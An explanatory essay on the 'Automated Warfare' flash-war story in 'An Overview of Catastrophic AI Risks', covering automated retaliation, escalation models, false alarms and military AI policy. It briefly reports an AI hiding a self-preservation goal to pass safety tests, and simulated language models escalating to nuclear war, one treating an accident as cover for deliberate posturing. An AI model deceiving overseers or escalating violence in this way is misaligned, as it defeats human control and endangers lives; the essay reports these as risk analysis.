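# The "Automated Warfare" story in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks"

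## What happens in the story, and where does it come from?

"Automated Warfare" is a four-paragraph fictional story in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a June 2023 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit. In the story, rival militaries give AI systems the authority to strike back at an attacker. One system reports an attack that is not happening, and automated retaliation ruins both sides before anyone understands the cause. Security analysts had for years discussed such "flash wars," in which automated systems attack and counter-attack too fast for humans to step in.

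Hendrycks and his colleagues usually write for AI researchers, but they wrote this paper for a wide audience, with pictures, stories and a simplified style. It sorts the dangers of AI into four categories: malicious use, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm; an AI race, in which competition pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe systems or cede control to them; organizational risks, in which human error and complex systems produce accidents; and rogue AIs, which pursue their own goals against human wishes. The stories, which Hendrycks and his colleagues call hypothetical, help readers envision the risks. They introduce "Automated Warfare" as one way an arms race could lead to disaster, without estimating how likely it is.

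The story closes section 3.1, on the military arms race. The chapter on the AI race then covers competition between companies and evolutionary pressures among AI systems, which it illustrates with a separate story called "Autonomous Economy". Although "Automated Warfare" is about a malfunction and the paper has a whole chapter on accidents, the story fits here because Hendrycks and colleagues treat race risks as structural. In their account, a fault becomes a catastrophe because rivalry has already led militaries to authorize the faulty system to fire.

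### The plot and its gaps

The militaries in the story begin with decision-support systems, which analyse intelligence or propose targets and plans, but leave the formal decision to a person. Officials supply intelligence about opponents' arms and strategies and ask for the most promising course of action. The systems' answers prove reliably better than humans', so officials give them more influence. Meanwhile, international tensions are rising.

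A new military technology then makes attacks faster and stealthier, leaving targets less time to respond. Military leaders fear that a surprise attack would do decisive damage before they could respond, and they doubt that they have what nuclear strategists call a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate even after a full surprise attack. Because AI systems decide faster than people, the leaders reluctantly turn to automated retaliation, in which a system counterattacks when it detects an attack, without waiting for a human decision.

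For years these same leaders had insisted on a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. Now they gradually give up this requirement in the name of national security. They know that a malfunction could cause inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent although neither side intended it, and they would prefer that every country automated less. But they don't trust their adversaries to hold back, so all sides automate more and more of the chain of command.

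One day a single system malfunctions and falsely reports an attack. It has the authority to retaliate instantly, and it does. The other side's systems retaliate in turn, and waves of attack and counter-attack follow. The people responding to the crisis struggle to find the source of the problem because the AI systems are not transparent. By the time they realise how the war started, it is over, "with devastating consequences for both sides".

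Hendrycks and colleagues name no country and give no date, weapon type or death toll. The new technology could be a missile, a drone swarm or a cyberweapon. The story does not mention nuclear weapons, although the pages before it discuss them at length and the chapter recommends that nuclear-armed states state clearly that a human must always make the decision to launch. Many readers will imagine a nuclear war, but the text fits a ruinous conventional war equally well. This vagueness lets the warning cover many kinds of conflict but makes it harder to test, since people would have very different amounts of time to respond to a missile in flight and to a cyberattack.

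The AI also has no hostile goals. It does what its owners empowered it to do, but acts on a wrong reading, so a perfectly obedient machine with the same fault could start the same war. In "Treacherous Turn", a story from the chapter on rogue AIs, a system instead learns to pass its safety tests while concealing a goal of self-preservation, and pursues its own ends once people depend on it.

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. It could well play a part in the story when officials decide to trust AI systems with retaliation. They have watched AI systems make good plans, but retaliation depends on a different skill, telling a real attack from a false one. The situations that call for this skill almost never arise, so they offer little practice. Automation bias has no part in the launch itself, because no person is involved at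 that point.

The plot needs several things to be true about the decision to automate:

- AI systems outperform officers reliably enough to earn authority over the use of force.
- A new weapon cuts warning time so far that a military waiting for human approval might lose its chance to retaliate.
- Leaders meet that threat by speeding up their response, and not by protecting enough of their forces to survive the first blow.
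- Neither side can find a way to assure the other that it is holding back.

It needs as much again to be true about the exchange that follows:

- One faulty system can launch an attack alone, with no second sensor or officer to contradict it.
- The other side's systems answer automatically, and forcefully enough to provoke a further reply.
- The rounds follow one another faster than people can intervene, even where weapons must cross physical distance.
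- No built-in limit or pause stops the exchange while operators look for the fault.

If one of these fails, a war might still break out, but it would be slower, smaller, or deliberate.

### How the paper prepares the story

Section 3.1 starts with lethal autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that such weapons will make wars easier to start, because leaders who risk no soldiers of their own face less opposition at home. In the story, however, the fault is in the systems for warning and retaliation, which might well fire ordinary missiles rather than autonomous weapons. The section then covers cyberwarfare. They worry that AI will help attackers hide their identity, so that a victim retaliates against the wrong country.

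A subsection with the same title prepares most directly for the story. It describes a loop in which AI speeds up combat, commanders can no longer keep up, they hand more decisions to AI, and combat speeds up again. Two precedents support the argument: in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false, and in the Flash Crash of 2010 trading algorithms amplified a fall in share prices. The last pages before the story discuss motive, with a numerical example of leaders who prefer a risk of extinction to near-certain defeat. They also quote Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who observed that deterrence "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". In the story, the promise of retaliation, which should keep an enemy from attacking, carries the error from one side to the other.

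Hendrycks and colleagues also state that there is already a willingness to let computers retaliate automatically. Their example is MonsterMind, a cyber-defence project of the US National Security Agency (NSA) that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2014. Their account of it changed between versions. In the June 2023 text on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, the NSA "has a program" that blocks cyberattacks autonomously, and its unique feature is that it would strike back with no human involvement. In the later version of the paper, the NSA "was developing" the system, which might retaliate automatically in the future.

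The revision is closer to the reporting. The article that the paper cites, Zetter's *Meet MonsterMind, the NSA Bot That Could Wage Cyberwar Autonomously* (2014), described a system under development that could be used for retaliatory strikes. The forum wording is more like a passage from *Wired*'s interview with Snowden, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014). In that passage, too, MonsterMind goes beyond stopping malware "at the point of entry" and fires back, but the passage only described what the software *would* do. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program* also called it a plan, and mentioned the risk of accidentally starting a war. All of this coverage goes back to Snowden. It is evidence that an agency was interested in automated retaliation, but not that a state had put it into service. The story is the same,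 word for word, in both versions.

### An older idea

Six years before the paper, Altmann and Sauer (2017) described an accidental war between machines in some detail in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. Jürgen Altmann is a physicist, Frank Sauer is a scholar of international relations, and both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Sauer (2017) explained on the committee's website that the article built on their blog post *Speed kills! Why we need to hit the brakes on "killer robots"*, which addressed the debate over autonomous weapons just before a United Nations meeting of experts on the subject. They used the Pentagon's definition of such weapons, which is based on the ability to select and engage targets without further human intervention.

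Altmann and Sauer's scenario begins in a severe political crisis, with two sides' drone swarms close together. The software on each side has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, by evading or by firing before it loses its own drones. Sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, an unexpected manoeuvre or a simple malfunction could trigger a reaction. No one can rehearse the encounter, so its outcome is unpredictable. Militaries that automate for speed also lose the time to check for false alarms. Altmann and Sauer contrast this with the Cold War, when ballistic missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours, and people used that time to check.

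They also gave a milder example of automated systems escalating in response to each other. In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing algorithms raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one seller noticed. A stock exchange has an authority that can suspend trading when algorithms drive prices out of control, but states have no authority above them that could step in. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that the spiral would arise only if both sides had autonomous weapons.

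Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, did much to popularize the phrase "flash war". In *Army of None* (2018), he titled one part "Flash War" and asked whether something like a stock-market flash crash could happen between armies. He thought that automating Petrov's decision could have been disastrous, but he considered nuclear command a niche and focused mainly on everyday brinkmanship. In 2013, for instance, China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. Japan announced that it would shoot down drones entering its territory, and China replied that it would treat this as an act of war and strike back. People can reconsider such threats before carrying them out, but if each government wrote its threat into software, the result would be close to the paired retaliation systems in "Automated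 Warfare".

Two of the people Scharre interviewed disagreed about how seriously to take the risk of a flash war. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of emerging technology, thought the concern was valid, though she worried more about a network of weapons than a lone one. She imagined autonomous patrols on both sides of the India-Pakistan border, each connected to other systems and with some permission to escalate in self-defence. Bradford Tousley, an office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, called automated trading a "great analogy" for the problems of military automation but did not expect a flash war. He pointed out that a hypersonic weapon might cover 700 miles in 20 minutes, which gives people time to act. He made an exception for cyber and electronic warfare, where a bad event can unfold in milliseconds. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid Tousley's objection,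 rather than answer it, by inventing a faster weapon whose speed they do not state. Scharre himself still presented flash war as a question in a more recent interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice.

The use of invented cases also had a precedent in Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, which constructed five scenarios in which such weapons might alter a crisis between the United States and an adversary. It is hard to establish how much of this literature Hendrycks and colleagues drew on. They cite *Army of None* for their definition of lethal autonomous weapons, give no source for the term "flash war", and do not cite Altmann and Sauer in the military section.

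Much of the plot was familiar by 2023, including the false alarm, the machines that respond to each other, and the comparison with financial markets. The motive for automating was familiar too. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that his country would delegate lethal authority to machines only where events move faster than humans can react, such as in cyber or electronic warfare. He conceded that a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force the US to reconsider.

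Hendrycks and colleagues mostly add a different account of where the danger lies and how it develops. Altmann and Sauer place it at the front, between swarms that meet in a crisis, and Roff places it in linked patrols along a border. In "Automated Warfare", it spreads through the chain of command over years, through steps that each seem sensible to the people who take them. The story starts with software that only gives advice and ends with a war caused by a fault in one machine, without any incident at a border. Because it is told in four paragraphs, it leaves out the obstacles to such a war that appear in the older literature, such as someone having 20 minutes to think or a second sensor disagreeing with the first.

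## Why would rivals automate retaliation if both would rather not?

The leaders in "Automated Warfare" know that a malfunction could start a war, but they automate anyway. Shortly before the story, Hendrycks and colleagues give a numerical example of how this could be rational. Military leaders might estimate that making weapons more autonomous brings a 10 percent chance of losing control over superhuman AI, which could lead to extinction. They might also estimate a 99 percent chance of losing a war if they hold back. People at war often believe they are fighting for their existence, so a leader may prefer the 10 percent risk.

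Whether automating is the better gamble depends on how much worse the leader considers extinction than defeat. Let C be the loss from extinction and D the loss from defeat, and suppose that automating removes the risk of defeat entirely. The expected loss is then 0.10C from automating and 0.99D from holding back, so automating looks better whenever C is below 9.9D. A leader who thinks extinction is five times as bad as defeat will automate, but one who thinks it is 20 times as bad will not.

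This argument depends almost entirely on the 99 percent figure. If restraint carries only a 5 percent risk of defeat, the threshold falls to 0.5D, so automating makes sense only if a leader thinks catastrophe is less than half as bad as defeat. Few leaders could think that, since a war that ruins both sides ruins their own. The numbers are illustrative, and the 10 percent is the chance of losing control of an AI system, not of a false alarm. Leaders in an acute crisis might believe that defeat is nearly certain unless they act, but the leaders in the story automate over years, before any war has begun, so 5 percent seems a more natural guess for most of that time.

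The calculation also leaves out the rival's choice, which could shift the threshold either way. If both sides automate, neither gains much, and a leader might still face an even chance of defeat. The expected loss from automating is then 0.10C plus 0.5D, and the threshold drops from 9.9D to 4.9D. But a leader who holds back is still exposed to malfunctions in the rival's systems. If those systems alone create a 6 percent risk of catastrophe, automating adds only four percentage points, and the threshold rises to about 25D.

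### Two games that fit the story

Game theorists distinguish two situations in which rivals can both automate even though they would prefer that neither did. In a prisoner's dilemma, automating is each side's best choice whatever the other does, because it gains an advantage over a rival that holds back and avoids a disadvantage against one that automates. In an assurance game, each side likes mutual restraint best and automates only because it fears that the other will. The table ranks the outcomes for one side, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

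| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| This side automates, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
| Both automate | 2 | 2 |
| This side holds back, the rival automates | 1 | 1 |

The story's leaders would prefer a world with less automation, as would the players in both games. But they automate because "they do not trust that their adversaries will refrain", which fits the assurance game better. In a prisoner's dilemma, a leader would automate even if certain that the rival would refrain. In the pages before the story, Hendrycks and colleagues describe something closer to the prisoner's dilemma, in which decisions are rational for each country but disastrous for the group.

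The difference between the two games affects what could keep both rivals from automating. Suppose the ranks in the table are actual payoffs, and p is the probability that the rival holds back. In the assurance game, holding back yields 1 + 3p on average and automating yields 2 + p, so holding back is better once p exceeds one half. An inspection that raises a leader's confidence from 40 to 60 percent would change the decision. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back yields 1 + 2p and automating yields 2 + 2p, so automating is one point better however confident the leader is. Inspections can still help, but only if they let a rival detect cheating and respond to it, so that the cheater's advantage doesn't last.

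Communication is also more useful in the assurance game, because a leader who intends to hold back wants the rival to know it. But saying so may not persuade the rival, since a leader who intends to automate would also like the rival to hold back. The worse it is to be the only side without automated retaliation, the more confident a leader needs to be that the rival will hold back.

That confidence would be hard to provide. Paul Scharre pointed out to 80,000 Hours that one country can count another's missile silos, but human control over a launch depends on software and internal procedures. No state will open its nuclear operations to a rival's inspectors, because what they learned could help the rival attack. But Scharre doesn't think verification is always necessary. If automating nuclear launch is unwise in itself, a country should refrain whatever its rivals do. The United States gave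 up biological weapons in a similar way, even though others might have kept small covert programmes. On this view, a rival's recklessness gives no reason to copy it, so nuclear launch fits neither of the two games.

### Does retaliation have to be fast?

Both games assume that a side without automated retaliation is at a serious disadvantage against a side that has it, which is doubtful for the major nuclear powers. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks are hard to find, so a state that has them could probably still retaliate after a first strike. It gains little by retaliating before the attacker's weapons arrive, and waiting gives other sensors time to confirm or refute the alarm. If the attack is small, waiting may also keep the war from growing. An attempt to destroy the whole arsenal would require enormous preparations that would be hard to hide, and the state could still retaliate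 afterwards.

The argument is weaker for missiles in silos, which an attacker can locate in advance. As Scharre told 80,000 Hours, the US and Russia have built their arsenals to survive a first strike, but a large one could still leave either of them badly weakened. This creates an incentive to "launch on warning", before the incoming missiles destroy the silos, and leaders would have only minutes to decide. A person can make the decision in that time, though perhaps not well. Scharre sees a case for using automation to detect attacks sooner and more reliably, which would give leaders more time. The leaders in the story respond to the same pressure by automating the decision to retaliate.

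A new technology would create much more pressure if it threatened the surviving forces themselves. One fear is that AI could combine data from many sensors to locate an opponent's weapons, and that precise missiles could then destroy them all. Scharre considers this extremely unlikely. The attacker would need to track nearly every submarine and mobile launcher in real time, and have missile defences to stop the one or two weapons it missed. Few leaders would be confident enough to try.

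The story's new weapon is "swifter and stealthier", and the plot depends more on the stealth. Hypersonic missiles are the obvious candidate, but the one in Bradford Tousley's example would take about as long to arrive as a Cold War ballistic missile. To cut warning time to almost nothing over hundreds of miles, even a hypersonic weapon would have to avoid detection for most of its flight.

Leaders might still automate because they feel vulnerable, even if they are not. Scharre worries about this more than about a successful disarming strike. He thinks China's nuclear build-up is probably in part a response to American drones, satellites and other advances that made its leaders feel exposed. That supports the story's account of leaders' fear, but not of how they respond to it. China built more weapons, an option the story's leaders do not consider.

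Christian Ruhl, who has researched military AI for the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, accepts that weapon speed limits how fast a nuclear war can unfold, but argues that a flash war could make a slower war more likely. Automated systems fighting in cyberspace might unintentionally break into parts of a rival's nuclear command and communications network, and the rival might mistake this for preparation for a first strike. This is plausible and doesn't require anyone to automate a nuclear launch. But it differs from "Automated Warfare" because people would make the final, mistaken decision, with at least some time to think.

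The pressure to automate is also strongest in cyberspace. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he expects cyber attackers and defenders to give up control to machines much sooner than other forces. Russian cyberattacks have sometimes disabled Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds, whereas he estimates that an exchange of missile salvos would take several hours. Lasers and short-range drone fights leave similarly little time to react. The story's premise that people are too slow is therefore strongest for kinds of combat that would not destroy a country by themselves.

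### How much control have militaries handed over?

In the story, more and more of the chain of command operates without human approval. Real governments have automated some decisions much faster than others, and they have been most cautious about launching nuclear weapons. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts that the United States and China jointly stated in 2024 that AI systems should not have the authority to launch them. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that human control was already official Pentagon policy and that Britain and France had made similar statements. He would like Russia to do the same.

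American legislators have proposed going further. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill in June 2026 that would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. One senator had separately proposed banning AI in nuclear targeting, but the draft contains no such ban. The bill was not yet law in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared it with the one the full House had passed. Neither the bill nor the statement with China gives a rival a way to check what the software does. Still, the two countries publicly agreed on restraint, which the leaders in the story never do.

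Decision-support systems have advanced much further, and they make the story's first step look realistic. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that the US military's Maven Smart System has helped generate more than 1,000 targets a day, or about one every 86 seconds, although many people may share the work of checking them. In the first 100 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the US bombed more targets than the coalition against Islamic State had in over six months. Critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

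In the story, officials trust AI because it has proved reliably better than people, but militaries do not seem to have waited for such proof. Keating cites reporting that Israeli personnel in Gaza often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system for identifying Hamas members, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10 percent of the time. A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 156 people, most of them children. Moffett notes that officials blamed outdated targeting data, not a fault in the technology. In these cases a person still formally made the decision, as when a false AI-assisted report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. If a military gives people more recommendations than they can examine, it can greatly weaken human control without abolishing it.

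Political pressure favors greater military use of AI. In 2026 the Pentagon launched a strategy to accelerate its use of AI, and Keating describes the US as one of several militaries pushing aggressively to integrate AI into surveillance, intelligence and targeting. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June President Trump directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. Faster adoption puts more software into the chain of command, though it does not necessarily mean automating retaliation.

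Weapons that attack on their own are a separate matter, and American rules already permit them. The main rule, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The Pentagon's 2023 revision left this phrase unchanged, according to an annotated copy from CNAS (2023), the Washington think tank where Scharre works. The Arms Control Association notes that the phrase has never been clearly defined. Many senior officers say that a human should stay in the loop, but Scharre told 80,000 Hours that this is not official US policy. The militaries in the story phase out a general requirement for human approval, but the US military has no such requirement.

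The Department of Defense directive also excludes autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, where automated exchanges could be fastest. The Senate committee's draft would tighten the requirements for the weapons it covers. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the Pentagon would have to keep records of failures and near misses. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

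The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command has almost the same name as the story but a more ordinary purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone operations*). A memo of 30 November set a target of initial operation by 1 October 2027. The command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation did not come (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). When Hegseth said in a speech that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Reuters, 2026, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*), he was arguing for cheap drones in large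 numbers, not for letting computers decide when to retaliate.

The plan does fit Scharre's view that the US and China are competing over AI adoption, not spending. He told 80,000 Hours that working out the best ways to use a technology matters most, and a country can do this without being first to get it. Such a contest still creates pressure, but it leaves each side room to decide which tasks to automate, whereas the leaders in the "Automated Warfare" story see only one way to keep up.

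In Ukraine, both sides have already used drones that killed without a person choosing the victims. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten Ukrainian drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in about 2024, with AI identifying the targets. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone with no link to an operator killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed it to attack fuel tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people running for shelter.

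These killings show that armies will give up control over individual strikes. They do so because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, and autonomy lets the drone continue without it, whereas the armies in the story automate because humans react too slowly. People still decided to launch these attacks and chose the area or the type of target. A system that detects an attack and starts a war in reply goes much further, although an army that gets used to autonomous strikes may find such a system less alarming.

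Governments have tried to negotiate limits on such weapons under the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026, Moffett reports, more than 70 states supported moving towards negotiations, and at the review conference in Geneva that November a clear majority initially backed a proposal to agree a binding protocol by 2028. But decisions there require consensus, so a single state can block them. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the two countries gradually cut back the text until, in the early hours of 21 November, Russia refused even the word "negotiate". The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left open. Experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the text should be binding, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*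 (2026), from the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞.

The outcome casts doubt on the story's claim that all sides would rather automate less. If Russia and the United States were in an assurance game over battlefield weapons, they should have welcomed talks that might reassure each about the other. Their resistance looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, or like two governments that want these weapons whether or not their rivals have them. They may also have expected that no one could verify a treaty, or have objected to this forum. The agreement between the US and China on nuclear launch is better evidence of a shared wish for restraint, but it covers the decision they have the least reason to automate, given a secure second strike.

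## Could one false alarm start a war too fast to stop?

If both sides in "Automated Warfare" have authorized machines to retaliate, a single malfunction can ruin them only when the false alarm passes every check, the rival's system strikes back, and nothing interrupts the exchange of attacks. It matters less that the systems are hard to understand, because people can stop an exchange without knowing what started it.

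Only the first alarm is false. Once the faulty system fires, the other side's sensors detect a real attack, and every later round of retaliation also responds to a real attack. Better sensors might therefore prevent the war, but they couldn't stop it once it had started.

### How many attacks would follow?

Suppose every attack, by either side, draws an automatic reply with the same probability q. The faulty system's attack is certain, a reply follows with probability q, a reply to that reply with probability q², and so on. The expected number of attacks is 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q).

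| Reply probability q | Expected number of attacks | Chance of ten or more attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 91% |

The story requires q to be close to 1 on both sides. If the faulty side replies to an attack with probability a and its rival with probability b, the expected number of attacks is (1 + b)/(1 − ab). When a and b are both 0.99, that number is 100. If a falls to 0.5, it drops to about four, even though the rival still answers almost every attack. One country can therefore shorten the war by restricting its own system, but it may have to leave an attack unanswered.

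The expected damage also depends on the size of each reply. If every reply is r times as large as the attack before it, the expected total damage is 1/(1 − qr) times that of the first attack, provided qr is below 1. At q = 0.9, the total stays below twice the first attack if each reply is half as large as the attack before it. If each reply is instead 20 percent larger, qr rises above 1 and only the supply of weapons limits the expected damage.

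*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a war of this second kind. States program "red lines" into their border drones, which respond to small violations with excessive force. Each counterattack crosses a more serious red line on the other side, until the fighting kills almost everyone. This can happen without any sensor failing, so a reliable warning system would not prevent it.

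In a real war, q would change from round to round. It would fall as a side lost radars and launchers, or as operators switched systems off, and it might rise once both sides were convinced that a war had begun. The Cold War suggests that people can keep q low. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the superpowers avoided war because they were good at de-escalating, not because the pressure to escalate was weak. But this is evidence about people and may not apply to machines. The paper predicts that autonomous systems in proxy wars will make escalation somewhat more likely in the near term, but notes that AI might help governments manage crises.

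### What stopped the Flash Crash?

According to "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", a trillion dollars of stock value vanished in minutes during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published the official account that September.

According to the regulators, an investment firm was using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, although few investors wanted to buy. In one 14-second stretch, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined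 holdings.

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading in the contracts for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, but most were back near their earlier prices within about half an hour. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The selling program did what its users had told it to do, so the crash resembles the case of the drones' red lines more than the malfunction in "Automated Warfare". It also shows that a halt can work before anyone understands what is happening. The halt worked after five seconds, while the regulators needed almost five months to explain the crash.

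As Altmann and Sauer pointed out, no authority above states could order a similar halt in a war. But each military could build one into its own system, for example by allowing a single automatic reply and requiring a person to approve the next. By the formula above, this would help even if the rival had no such rule. Unlike a trading halt, though, the pause would not bind the other side, so a military that paused alone might take more hits. A state that was sure it could retaliate after an attack could accept that risk, but a military relying on a drone swarm that might be destroyed within seconds could not.

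Other things might slow or stop a war. Missiles take time to reach their targets, and the side at fault could call its rival and admit the error, though this would only help if the rival believed it. But no one can undo strikes that have already happened.

### Why did Petrov doubt the warning?

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet warning system showed Stanislav Petrov one American missile launch and then four more. He had reason to doubt the warnings because he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm.

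Hendrycks and colleagues think a Soviet counterstrike would have been likely if Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine, and that the same alarm could have started a nuclear war if an AI had been in control. The claim about Petrov may be too strong. He had no authority to launch, and his superiors could have waited for radar to confirm the warning. But tensions were high, only weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, and his superiors might have been less sceptical than he was.

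An AI's response to the alarm would have depended on its instructions. It would have held its fire, as Petrov did, if it required confirmation from radar, but not if it relied on the satellites alone. It would also have needed a rule about how large a plausible attack would be, which Petrov judged from his general understanding of nuclear strategy.

There is a good case that the Soviet Union needed more automation in 1983, starting with better sensors. If more satellites had watched the same area from different angles, software could have filtered out the sunlight before any alarm sounded, and Petrov would not have had to judge whether the alarm was real. On this view, militaries should automate error detection and leave retaliation to people.

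American false alarms support this argument. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the North American air defence command and appeared as a mass Soviet attack. Fighters took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and dismissed the warning within minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced changing counts of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines before officers determined that there was no attack. In both cases, one part of the system was faulty and the rest showed no attack.

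The story's stealthy new weapon would weaken this protection. Suppose that radar detects 95 percent of real attacks and never raises a false alarm. If it shows nothing, the odds that an attack is under way fall to one-twentieth of what they were. If radar detects only 20 percent of attacks and shows nothing, the odds fall only to four-fifths of what they were. A second sensor would then do little to expose a false alarm, because it would usually show nothing during a real attack too.

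People can cause false alarms as well as catch them. In the introduction to their paper, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American warships dropped small depth charges to force it to the surface. The crew had no radio contact and didn't know whether war had begun. No machine had failed, but the captain and the political officer drew the wrong conclusion from the explosions and agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo. They didn't fire only because Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla's commander, happened to be aboard and persuaded the captain to wait.

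### When a false alarm does lead to an attack

Air defence comes closer to the story, because crews have seconds or minutes to decide and their systems do much of the identification. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. On 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado that it had classified as a missile aimed at its radar. On 2 April, another misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. These shootdowns are examples of automation bias. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

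Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot's instruments warned that a radar had locked on to the plane, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar. It belonged to a Patriot battery. No one was hurt, and the exchange went no further because the pilot and the battery's crew were on the same side and soon learned of the mistake.

Twenty-one years later, the cruiser USS Gettysburg made a similar error in the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* recounts that the ship fired two missiles at two American jets within about a minute, hitting one and missing the other. A legal officer in the strike group noticed friendly markings on a contact that others were treating as an anti-ship missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos: how the Navy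 shot down its own jet* (2025), the investigation found that the battle watch captain then gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes.

Stopping the attack took much longer than launching it, even with people present and an open radio channel. Five minutes would be far too slow in a clash between drone swarms. With ballistic missiles that take up to half an hour to arrive, five minutes would still leave time to stop some later rounds. Between rivals, the victims of a mistaken attack also could not simply call the ship that was firing.

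### What simulations can test

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes a wargame set in a future East Asian crisis. Human players commanded forces with many autonomous systems and sometimes changed how much autonomy these had in order to signal resolve. The speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also warned that machines may be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation, which would raise q. The game shows that experienced people find this kind of escalation plausible, but a single game cannot establish how often it would happen.

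In more recent simulations, described in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. An accident rule occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model knew the change was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games.

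A model's move became all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. The other two cases were GPT-5.2's, and both came from the accident rule, although some of Payne's footnotes describe them as choices. GPT-5.2 had already escalated a long way by choosing a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the rule raised both to the maximum. Both accidents came on the last turn of a game, so the games don't show whether the other side would have retaliated.

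In the rest of the play, the opposing model de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 actions at the nuclear level. If all the other responses were counterattacks, q would be 0.75, for an average of four attacks. But these actions include threats and alerts, and a model that stayed at the same level may not have been retaliating. Some models also reasoned that their own accidents could help them. One wrote that its accidental move might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Leaders who thought this way might not hurry to admit that their machine had made an error.

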